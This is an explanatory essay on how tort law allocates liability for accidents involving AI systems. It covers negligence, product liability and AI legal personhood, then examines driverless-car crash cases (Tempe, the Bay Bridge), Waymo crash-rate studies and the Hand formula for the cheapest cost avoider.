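# Allocating liability for harms in chains of human and AI decisions

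## How the law decides who pays for an accident

Liability is a legal obligation to answer for a harm, usually by paying money to the person who suffered it. Liability for accidents comes mainly from tort law, the body of rules about wrongful acts and omissions that injure people or damage their property. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Textbook examples usually involve one careless person, such as a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg or a motorist looking at a phone. Accidents that involve artificial intelligence often have more decision-makers. Several people and companies, and at least one piece of software, may have made decisions that led to the injury, and a court has to decide who pays.

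In a hypothetical case, a robotics company builds a knee-high delivery robot and writes its software. A grocery chain buys forty and runs them on paths shared by cyclists and pedestrians. A shop assistant loads one and sends it to a customer's address. On the way, the robot brakes hard because its sensors detect something behind a hedge. A cyclist riding close behind swerves around it and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

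The robotics company is the developer here, the grocery chain is the deployer (the party that offers or operates the system), and the assistant is the user. The cyclist and the pedestrian did not choose any involvement with the robot. The hard stop was lawful but unexpected to everyone nearby. Real chains can be much longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven stages between collecting the training data and monitoring the finished system. A different company may handle each stage, sometimes in a different country.

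### What a negligence claim requires

The pedestrian would most likely sue for negligence. Negligence is a fault rule, which means a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires and this caused the harm. The pedestrian must prove a duty, a breach of it, some damage, and both a factual and a foreseeable connection between the breach and the damage. Each must be proved on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

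The duty is easy to show for the cyclist, who owes reasonable care to everyone else on the path, but harder to show for those further up the chain. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the British Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harms, which the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarizes. On the taskforce's reading of English law, a radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not software helps to read the scan. The developer of a narrow scan-reading tool may also owe a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model on which the tool is built probably owes none for uses it could not foresee.

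Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would. Riding too close to stop in time is plausibly a breach, but the robot's stop is not, because only people and companies owe duties of care. To hold the developer liable, the pedestrian has to find a careless human choice that led to the stop, perhaps an engineer's decision a year earlier about how readily the robot should brake.

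To decide factual cause, courts ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Most accidents have several causes in this sense. There would have been no swerve if either the cyclist had kept a longer distance or the robot had rolled on. The test can be hard to apply to AI systems. If nobody knows why a system produced its output, it is difficult to prove that more careful training or testing would have changed it. The Law Commission points out that a victim who tries may need expensive experts and data that the developer guards as a trade secret.

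The requirement of a foreseeable connection (American lawyers say "proximate cause") limits liability to harms that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Negligence law does not require the defendant to have foreseen how the harm would happen or to have thought it likely, so the unpredictability of software is a weaker defense than it seems. The Law Commission gives the example of a household cleaning robot that injures an infant in one home, for reasons no one can work out. Its makers had followed every standard, designed it to recognize people and avoid hurting them, and seen it do so in an enormous number of tests. They could argue that they had no way to foresee the injury, but for foreseeability it is enough that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child somehow.

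The makers may still owe nothing if they took every reasonable precaution, because they then breached no duty. The family bears the loss. Economists call this the residual loss, the harm that remains when everyone has taken the care the law requires. The Law Commission does not treat every such case as a defect in the law, since people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. That is a fair description, but it leaves open whether it is tolerable for nobody to be liable when one company's software runs in a million homes and the residual loss comes from a single design.

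Damage is the remaining element. Physical injury and broken property qualify, while courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took reasonable care, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* defines it. European legal systems impose it on groups such as the keepers of animals and the operators of nuclear plants and aircraft. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, give the usual justification that the defendant created the risk and profits from the activity. To balance the rule, legislators often cap the damages or limit the kinds of harm it covers, and they sometimes also require insurance. Other rules fall between strict liability and negligence. For example, a court may presume that a building's owner was careless unless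 the owner proves otherwise.

Under a strict liability rule for delivery robots, the pedestrian would no longer have to prove that the engineer's decision about braking was careless, only that the robot's operation caused the injury.

Product liability is the form of strict liability that matters most for AI, but it is less strict than that term suggests. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of US product law, reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, recognizes three kinds of defect. An early paper on driverless cars from the think tank Brookings gives a vehicle example of each.

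A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. If a carmaker has well-tested braking software but mistakenly ships one car with a flawed prototype version, and that car crashes, the carmaker is liable no matter how careful it was.

A product has a design defect when every unit is too dangerous even though it was built as the maker intended. Suppose a partly automated car hands control back to its driver, the driver takes over too late, and someone is hurt. The victim argues that the car should have warned the driver earlier. The maker replies that the warning was early enough and that an earlier one would have required very expensive sensors for little gain. Courts often settle such disputes with a risk-utility test, which compares the dangers of the design with its usefulness and with the alternatives.

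Failure to warn covers a product that comes without adequate information about its risks. Makers respond by warning about nearly everything. Mercedes-Benz told owners of its automatic braking system to pay attention to traffic at all times, even with the system on.

Of the three kinds of product defect, only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability. In a model jury instruction, the New Jersey Courts explain the risk-utility test in terms of what a "reasonably careful manufacturer" would have sold, which is close to the wording of negligence. The delivery robot worked as designed, so the pedestrian would have to argue that its design or its warnings were defective. Either argument depends on whether the developer made a reasonable choice.

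Product liability law may also exclude software. In Britain, the statute generally applies only where the AI is part of a physical product, according to A&O Shearman, so it could cover the delivery robot but not a chatbot. In the European Union, by contrast, member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that extends product liability to AI and other software, Inside Privacy (2026) reports.

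### Why the software cannot be the defendant

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe duties, or be sued or prosecuted. Whatever part it played in an accident, a human being or a company must be held responsible, or the victim gets no compensation.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, and other state legislatures have bills pending. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* also denies personhood to land, bodies of water and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes such laws for permanently closing a scientific question, but it accepts the legislators' worry that companies will try to shift liability onto their software.

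At least one company has tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. When Moffatt sought the difference, Air Canada denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the website.

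The rest of the case was ordinary negligence. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. The loss was the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the $979.48 the flights should have cost. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. Nobody needed to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and the decision does not name a developer.

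California has since barred this argument. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defense. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of any other person. In the delivery case, the robotics company could still argue that the cyclist was at fault.

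Software's lack of legal personality also disadvantages victims in one respect. An employer normally pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that this rule doesn't cover software in English law, because it requires a legal person who committed the wrong. The grocery chain therefore pays if a human courier carelessly knocks someone down, but if its robot does the same thing, the victim has to prove a defect or show that somebody at the chain or the developer was careless.

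### Causing, being at fault, being charged and paying

People often use "responsible" to mean four different things. One is helping to cause the harm, as the robot's stop and the cyclist's swerve both helped to cause the broken wrist. This is a matter of fact and implies no criticism of anyone. Another is being at fault, which means having taken less care than the law requires. On the facts so far, only the cyclist was at fault.

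Being charged with an accident is different from being held liable for it. A police officer may fine the cyclist, and an insurance adjuster may assign the claim to the cyclist's policy, even though no court has examined how the robot brakes. A criminal charge doesn't settle the civil question either. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but a claimant only on the balance of probabilities, so a driver whom a jury acquits may still lose the lawsuit. In statistics, too, the number of crashes charged to a party can be much lower than the number it helped to cause.

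The party that finally pays may be none of these, because employers pay for their employees and insurers pay for their customers. The Jurisdiction Taskforce gives the example of a British hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The taskforce expects companies to allocate most liability among themselves by contract. A&O Shearman warns that firms in the middle of the chain may be liable to their customers but unable to pass the loss on to the model developer. Courts have further rules for dividing damages when several parties are at fault for one injury.

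### Compensation and deterrence

Liability in accident cases mainly aims to compensate the injured and to give people a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. It also aims to punish, mostly when conduct is egregious. The California Senate Judiciary Committee relied on the first two aims in defending its bill, and added that a party with immunity loses its reason to be careful.

A single payment can compensate the victim but achieve little deterrence. If the cyclist's insurer covers the pedestrian's medical bills and lost wages, the payment deters only the cyclist, who may keep a longer distance in future. It does not deter the robotics company, even if the company was the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

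Fault rules can even make a safety measure look like a legal risk. The Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that a developer who issues software updates to fix dangers may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman recognises that this could discourage updates but expects other pressures to outweigh the effect, since withholding a fix may breach a duty the developer already has and makes an accident more likely. The firm is probably right about known and serious dangers, but this is less clear for a robot whose hard stops are lawful and for whose accidents somebody else is always held liable.

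The robotics company could reduce injuries by fitting a brake light and tuning the robot to slow down earlier. It could instead leave the braking alone and make sure that whoever was riding behind is at fault whenever someone gets hurt. A liability rule should be judged by whether it rewards the company for reducing harm or only for avoiding blame.

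## Lawful but unexpected driving: who is charged, and how often

When one vehicle runs into the back of another, police, insurers and courts normally start by assuming that the one behind is at fault. This assumption is much older than driving software, and it covers the cyclist who rode too close behind the delivery robot. So when a driverless car stops hard for something nobody else can see, the driver behind will usually be held responsible for the collision. Crash data can show how often driverless cars are hit from behind, and whether this happens to them more often than to human drivers.

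### Why the driver behind is usually at fault

The rule is based on a duty to keep a safe distance. Section 21703 of California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given its speed, the traffic and the condition of the road. Section 28-730 of Arizona's statutes has almost the same wording. Neither sets a distance in feet or seconds, though engineers have written formulas for calculating one.

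The driver in front has to react to the road ahead and cannot choose who follows, while the driver behind can see the car in front and choose how much distance to leave. Sharp braking is ordinary in traffic, so a careful driver leaves room for it.

When one car rear-ends another, the likely explanations are that the rear driver was following too closely, driving too fast or not paying attention. Some states turn this inference into a formal presumption. In Florida, a front driver who sues after a rear-end crash can rely on a presumption that the rear driver's negligence was the sole cause. The rear driver then has to produce evidence of another explanation. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Birge v. Charron* (2012) that once there is evidence from which a jury could find the front driver negligent, the presumption no longer applies and the jury decides how far each driver was at fault.

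California reaches a similar result in a different way. Section 669 of its Evidence Code presumes that a person failed to use due care if they broke a safety law and so caused the kind of accident the law exists to prevent. A driver who breaks the following-distance rule and hits the car in front fits that description.

A sudden stop can shift blame to the driver in front. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales* (2001) that an abrupt stop rebuts the presumption against the driver behind only if it happens at a time and place where that driver could not reasonably expect it. Stopping for a red light, a queue or a pedestrian therefore leaves the presumption in place, while stopping dead on an open highway for no reason may rebut it. California requires drivers to signal before they stop or suddenly slow down, if they have the opportunity (section 22109), and brake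 lights normally meet this requirement.

The other main exception is the unsafe lane change. Section 22107 of the California code forbids drivers from moving left or right until it is reasonably safe. Someone who cuts into a short gap and then brakes has used up the distance the driver behind was keeping and left that driver no time to restore it.

Automated driving makes the sudden-stop exception harder to apply, because a car may brake for an obstacle that does not exist. Tesla owners call this phantom braking. Forbes' *An 8-Car Pileup Started By A Tesla In Autopilot Opens Up Many Complex Issues* says the driver behind is still at fault in such a case, unless the car in front has just changed lanes. That is probably too strong for a state like Florida, where a stop with no cause on an open road is the kind of evidence that sends a case to the jury. But the driver behind would have to show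 that nothing was there, which is difficult without the front car's sensor recordings. If the hazard was real but hidden, like whatever was behind the hedge in the robot example, the stop had a good reason and the exception is unlikely to help the driver behind.

### Tempe, September 2025

At 1:21 a.m. on September 14, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody on board was heading north through Tempe, Arizona. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described what followed in a crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713*, the car was in the rightmost lane with its turn signal on, slowing to turn into a parking lot. It was moving at 8 mph and yielding to a pedestrian who was crossing the entrance to the lot.

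A motorcycle came up behind the Waymo in the same lane and hit its rear left corner. The rider, who was 18, fell into the roadway to the left of the car. A Chevrolet Camaro in the next lane then passed the Waymo and struck him, and its driver left the scene. The rider died.

Detectives identified the Camaro's driver as a 19-year-old woman, who turned herself in several hours later. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) describes her visit to a bar that evening and lists one pending charge, a class 3 felony for failing to stop at a collision involving death. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Charges submitted in deadly Tempe hit-and-run crash* reported that police had submitted charges by the summer of 2026.

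This charge concerns what she did after the collision. The same Arizona statute raises the offense to a class 2 felony if the driver who fled also caused the accident. She could therefore be convicted on the class 3 charge without anyone deciding whether she could have avoided a person who had fallen into her lane moments earlier.

The police statement also does not assign fault for the first impact. Osmonbekov's *Motorcyclist dead after accident involving a Waymo near Tempe campus* reports that a Waymo spokesperson said on the day of the crash that the motorcycle had rear-ended the company's car. On Waymo's account, the motorcyclist would be at fault under the usual rule. Neither exception would apply, because the car had not changed lanes and had its signal on as it slowed for a pedestrian.

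But the company's report does not give the motorcycle's speed, how sharply the car slowed, or how long the signal had been on, and these facts could change this picture. The point of contact, at the left corner, would fit either a rider who was inattentive until the last moment and then swerved or one who was trying to pass a car that slowed earlier than expected.

A civil court would also have to ask whether the fall alone would have killed the rider, who took two blows within seconds. If so, the Camaro's driver did not cause the death in the "but for" sense. If he would have survived the fall, both collisions were necessary causes, and the court would have to decide which of the people and companies involved had been careless.

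### The Bay Bridge, November 2022

On Thanksgiving Day 2022, a Tesla Model S moved into the far-left lane of San Francisco's Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. The eight-vehicle pile-up that followed injured nine people, including a 2-year-old, and blocked the bridge for over an hour, The Intercept (2023) reports. Unlike the Waymo, the Tesla had a person at the wheel, who told police he had been using "Full Self-Driving", a Tesla feature that had become available across North America that day. Despite its name, the feature requires a person to watch while the software drives and to step in when necessary.

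The California Highway Patrol cited five drivers, according to Forbes's account of the police report. It cited the Tesla's driver for an unsafe lane change, and the drivers of the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth cars for driving too fast or following too closely. Three of those four put their own speed at 65 or 70 mph, on a bridge with a 50 mph limit. Police did not cite the drivers of the two cars directly behind the Tesla, or the driver of the sixth car, who said he had stopped ten feet short of the car ahead before somebody hit him from behind.

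This pattern fits the rear-end rule and its lane-change exception well. The Tesla had cut into the gap in front of the car behind it, so the driver in front was at fault there. Further back, nobody had cut in, and drivers who could not stop in time were held responsible for their own speed.

The officer could not determine whether the software was operating or whether the driver's statement was accurate, according to the police report quoted in KTVU's *Surveillance video shows moment Tesla S brakes on Bay Bridge before 8-car pileup*. This hardly mattered for the citation. According to GDN Online, the police wrote that the driver should have taken control manually if the software had malfunctioned. On that reasoning, the driver was at fault whether he or the software had changed lanes.

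McFarland's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* reports that, according to federal data released later, a driver-assistance system had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash and the Tesla had slowed to 7 mph. That makes the driver's account more plausible, but 30 seconds is long enough for him to have switched off or overridden the system. According to Forbes, Full Self-Driving handed control to Autopilot, Tesla's older system, on highways, so the driver was probably wrong about which one he was using. Forbes also reports that the turn signal blinked only briefly, which led some observers to suspect that he had triggered the lane change himself.

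NHTSA said it was opening an investigation. The highway patrol was not responsible for deciding whether the braking was a product defect, because traffic citations go to drivers. According to Forbes, a product liability claim against Tesla is unlikely to succeed because the company explicitly tells drivers that they must watch the road and stay in control.

### Whether other drivers hit Waymo's cars more often

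Two crashes are too few to show whether automated cars lead other people into accidents more often than human drivers do, though early observers had some reason to suspect it. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 322 crashes that companies reported to California between 2018 and January 2024 and found that the automated car was damaged most often at the rear.

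*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with human drivers. Its authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. They began with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021, which covered 977 incidents up to the end of 2024 after duplicates were removed. They then dropped cases where a person was driving, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred, along with two that had no usable description, leaving 736.

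Most of these incidents were trivial. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes to the police. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo in driverless operation. These judgments are subjective and depend on descriptions that the operators wrote.

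For comparison with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. They excluded interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06.

The rear-end figures bear most directly on lawful but unexpected stops. In two-vehicle crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle from behind 0.43 times per million miles and were hit from behind at the same rate. The two rates have to match because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Waymos hit another vehicle from behind 0.04 times per million miles, 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less often.

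The best estimate is that Waymo's cars were involved in fewer crashes of the kind normally charged to someone else. This estimate is not firm, because it rests on 13 crashes in which a Waymo car was struck, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. The 91% figure rests on only two crashes, but its whole confidence interval lies far below the human rate.

The driving conditions also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. No mileage figures exist by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for this. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it fairly represents the traffic Waymo replaces but is a low standard for a careful driver. The result applies only to Waymo because no other operator had published the mileage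 needed to calculate a rate.

### Why the share of struck crashes is misleading

If the human rates of striking and being struck are both set at 100, Waymo's rates in the same figures are 9 and 60. Its cars were therefore the struck vehicle in 60 of every 69 rear-end crashes, or 87%, against 50% for human drivers. (The actual counts, 13 out of 15, give the same percentage.) Someone who saw only the 87% might conclude that Waymo's braking provokes collisions, even though both of Waymo's rates are lower than the human rates.

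The share is high mainly because Waymo's cars rarely hit anyone from behind. The table keeps Waymo's striking rate at 9 and varies how often other drivers hit its cars. Only the row marked as observed comes from Teoh and colleagues' figures; the other Waymo rows are hypothetical.

| Rate at which others hit the car from behind | As striking car | As struck car | Struck share | All rear-end crashes |
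|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Waymo, if 91% lower | 9 | 9 | 50% | 18 |
| Waymo, 40% lower (observed) | 9 | 60 | 87% | 69 |
| Waymo, if unchanged | 9 | 100 | 92% | 109 |
| Waymo, if 50% higher | 9 | 150 | 94% | 159 |
| Waymo, if doubled | 9 | 200 | 96% | 209 |

The struck share is a very poor guide to whether a car provokes collisions, because it rises by only nine percentage points from the observed row to the last, while the number of crashes triples.

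The last row also shows the opposite mistake. In that row, other drivers hit Waymo's cars twice as often as they hit human drivers, and Waymo's cars have more rear-end crashes in total, but they are the striking car 91% less often. If the driver behind is always at fault, Waymo's at-fault rate in that row would be as low as its actual rate.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) with the mix for human drivers. The ADS data come from every company that reports to NHTSA, and the human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes. The study needs no mileage figures, so it can include companies that do not publish any. For rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang divided the number of times the automated vehicle was the striking car by the number of times it was the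 struck car. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1.000 for human drivers.

A ratio of 0.121 means that the automated vehicle was the struck car in about 89% of these crashes, close to the 87% above. The agreement suggests that the counting is sound, but the two studies are not independent because they draw on the same federal reports. When Jang left out the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, with a much wider interval.

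Jang's reading of this ratio as a measure of safe driving relies on a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that the number of times other drivers hit a vehicle reflects how much that vehicle is on the road. If the assumption holds, a low ratio means that automated vehicles rarely run into others. It fails if a vehicle's driving style makes other drivers more likely to hit it. Jang gives abrupt braking as an example and accepts that it would make automated vehicles look better than they are. If abrupt braking had doubled the number of crashes in which they were struck, the ratio without that effect would have been 0.242. Automated vehicles would still strike others much less than human drivers do, but the published figure would have exaggerated the difference because the collisions caused by their braking lowered the ratio.

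Jang looked for signs of this bias. In several other types of crash, automated vehicles were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven ones. In same-direction sideswipes, for instance, 65% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary less often than human-driven ones, at 52% compared with 65%. Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias in rear-end crashes.

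That is weak reassurance, because whether a car had stopped before the impact is little evidence of how sharply it had been braking. A car that brakes hard with someone close behind may well be hit while it is still moving, which would lower the stationary share rather than raise it. The check therefore cannot rule out provoked collisions. The ratio alone also doesn't show how many rear-end crashes there were, and finding that requires going back to crashes per mile.

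### Other types of crash

Rear-end collisions are a small part of the safety record, and a car that brakes readily may prevent other kinds of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's own study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% below the human benchmark and the rate of crashes that set off an airbag was 91% below it.

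Injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians also fell by a statistically significant amount, as did single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier collision). Rear-end collisions showed no significant decrease. None of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase. Because the numbers are small, this does not rule out an increase, but it makes a large one unlikely in the common types of crash.

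Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own method. Waymo's rate for crashes at an angle, which are typical of intersections, was 61% lower than the human rate. Crashes involving cyclists were the only type for which Waymo's estimated rate was higher, but there were only three, so the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

If a sensitive braking system causes a few more rear-end bumps but prevents more serious crashes at intersections, it reduces total harm, and a rule that discouraged it would be a mistake. However, lower total harm does not show whether gentler stops would have given the same protection. A car can be safer than a human driver and still cause some crashes that a better-tuned car would have avoided.

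### Counting claims and counting crashes

Insurance liability claims are another common measure of safety. A third-party liability claim is a demand that a driver or the driver's insurer pay for someone else's loss. Jang mentions a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that compared such claims against Waymo with a human benchmark adjusted for zip code and found substantial reductions.

Insurance claims can include crashes that nobody reports to the police. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that police never heard about more than half of American crashes in 2019. Insurers also have a financial reason to check what happened. But claims records are hard for researchers to get and may cover only certain places and periods.

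The more basic difference is that liability claims depend on fault. If a driver runs into the back of a Waymo, the driver's insurer normally pays for the damage to both parties, and Waymo's record contains at most a failed claim. A fall in liability claims therefore means that the company is at fault less often, but it doesn't directly measure how often its cars help to cause crashes without being at fault.

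The rear-end figures show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. If the striking car were always at fault, a count of at-fault crashes would put Waymo 91% below human drivers. A count of all rear-end crashes would put it about 65% below (69 against 200). Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to know how many people get hurt needs the 65%.

Across all types of crash, Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the primary contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. A measure based on fault would leave out at least the other 54. The category "not the primary contributor" combines many crashes that were surely beyond the car's control, such as a driver running a red light and hitting its side, with others in which the car may have surprised someone by stopping.

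Counting every crash has the opposite weakness, because it treats a Waymo hit by a drunk driver while stopped at a light the same as one that brakes for a phantom obstacle. It can also miss crashes in which the automated car touches nothing. On the Bay Bridge, the driver behind the Tesla said he had stopped in time and hit it only when another car pushed him forward. With a little more room, the pile-up would have happened without anyone touching the Tesla. Operators had to report crashes their vehicles allegedly contributed to, even without contact, but someone had to notice the connection first.

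Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports an analysis of 88 police-reported Waymo crashes in the Phoenix area from September 2020 to the end of 2024. The other driver fled in 43 of them, a per-mile rate 2.4 times that of police-reported hit-and-runs for human drivers in the county. The article does not identify who carried out the analysis, and Waymo says it may simply report such incidents more consistently than the public does.

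Waymo's explanation is plausible, and it shows why the choice of cases matters. Teoh and colleagues counted only 31 driverless Waymo crashes in Phoenix from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported, about a third of the 88 that police recorded. The two counts differ somewhat in period and perhaps in whether they include cars with a test driver. Still, a company that calls the police about scrapes most people would ignore will look worse in raw police data, and researchers who filter out those scrapes must judge for themselves which ones to drop.

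### Injuries from braking alone

Some harm from hard braking involves no collision, so crash counts leave it out. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the news site TechCrunch based on workplace injury records. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days. In at least two other incidents, the car braked for no clear reason. Test drivers at Zoox, another driverless taxi company, described repeated abrupt stops, some for debris that did not exist.

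Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for millions of miles of testing. Both replies are reasonable, if limited. The vehicles were also being tested with a person on board, so their software may have been less mature than the version that carries the public.

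The injuries show that some of these cars brake hard enough to hurt a person in the driver's seat, sometimes without an apparent cause, but not how often such a stop leads the driver behind to crash. Neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang measured how sharply the front car was braking or how closely the other was following, so they cannot separate the effect of braking style from other differences between a Waymo and a human driver.

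A company could try to isolate it by running two versions of its software on the same streets, identical except for how they brake, but comparing their crashes would be slow. At 0.26 struck crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take roughly 1.4 billion miles for each version. Waymo drives a little over four million miles a week, according to Focal News, so each version would need more than six years of the whole fleet's driving.

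Near misses would give an answer much sooner. Driverless cars have rear-facing sensors, so for every hard stop the company could record how close the vehicle behind was, how hard its driver had to brake and whether it swerved. The company could then check how many of those stops were for a real hazard.

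## Finding the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Records of near misses could show that a gentler stop would have prevented a particular crash. That alone would not mean the company should have made its cars stop more gently, because a car that brakes gently may hit whatever it was braking for, and someone else might have prevented the same crash with less expense or risk.

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, built a theory of accident law on such comparisons in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *Neologisms Revisited* (Calabresi, 2005) looks back on the book and lists four functions of accident law. The first is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, and the cheapest cost avoider is the party best able to do that.

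### The Hand formula

American courts already had a way to weigh precautions against accidents, which came from federal appeals judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). The case concerned a barge that sank in New York harbor during the Second World War after a chain of decisions. A tug's crew wanted to cast off a line between two rows of moored barges, so the captain sent a deckhand and another company's harbormaster to check that the barges were secure. They adjusted the mooring lines and cast off, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, ran against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

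Hand considered each precaution separately. The attendant could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, because the two men would have ignored any protest, so the attendant's absence did not affect who paid for the collision damage, but it did affect who paid for the sinking. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). In a crowded wartime harbor, having someone aboard during working hours was worth the trouble, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the sinking damage.

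Hand put no numbers into the formula and had warned in an earlier case that its quantities are nearly impossible to estimate, but invented numbers can show how it works. Suppose each robot run by the robotics company from the delivery example has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an injury by stopping hard. If an injury costs $20,000, P times L is $20 per robot per year. If a device would remove the risk entirely, the company is negligent for not fitting it when it costs $15 per robot per year, but not when it costs $25.

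Few precautions remove a risk entirely, and many come in degrees. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, describes people choosing a level of precaution by weighing its cost against the accidents it prevents. The marginal Hand formula compares the cost of each extra step of care with the further harm that step prevents. Suppose the developer can tune the braking software in rounds, each of which costs $20,000 a year and halves the remaining risk across the 5,000 robots.

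| Rounds of tuning | Cost of tuning | Expected cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $12,500 | $72,500 |

Two rounds are the right amount, because the third costs $20,000 and prevents only $12,500 of harm. A court that compared three rounds with none would miss this, because the three together cost $60,000 and prevent $87,500 of harm.

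After two rounds, $25,000 of harm is left each year. Under a fault rule, the injured people bear this residual loss. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticizes the formula for this, because companies engage in too much of the risky activity when reasonable risks fall on other people.

### Choosing who should do the comparing

The formula can also go wrong when either of two parties could have prevented the accident. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff gave an example in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). An injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule that a negligent victim recovers nothing, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or lose the lawsuit. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs $45 more than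 necessary. But abolishing the rule leaves victims with no reason to prevent accidents that they could prevent more cheaply than the injurer.

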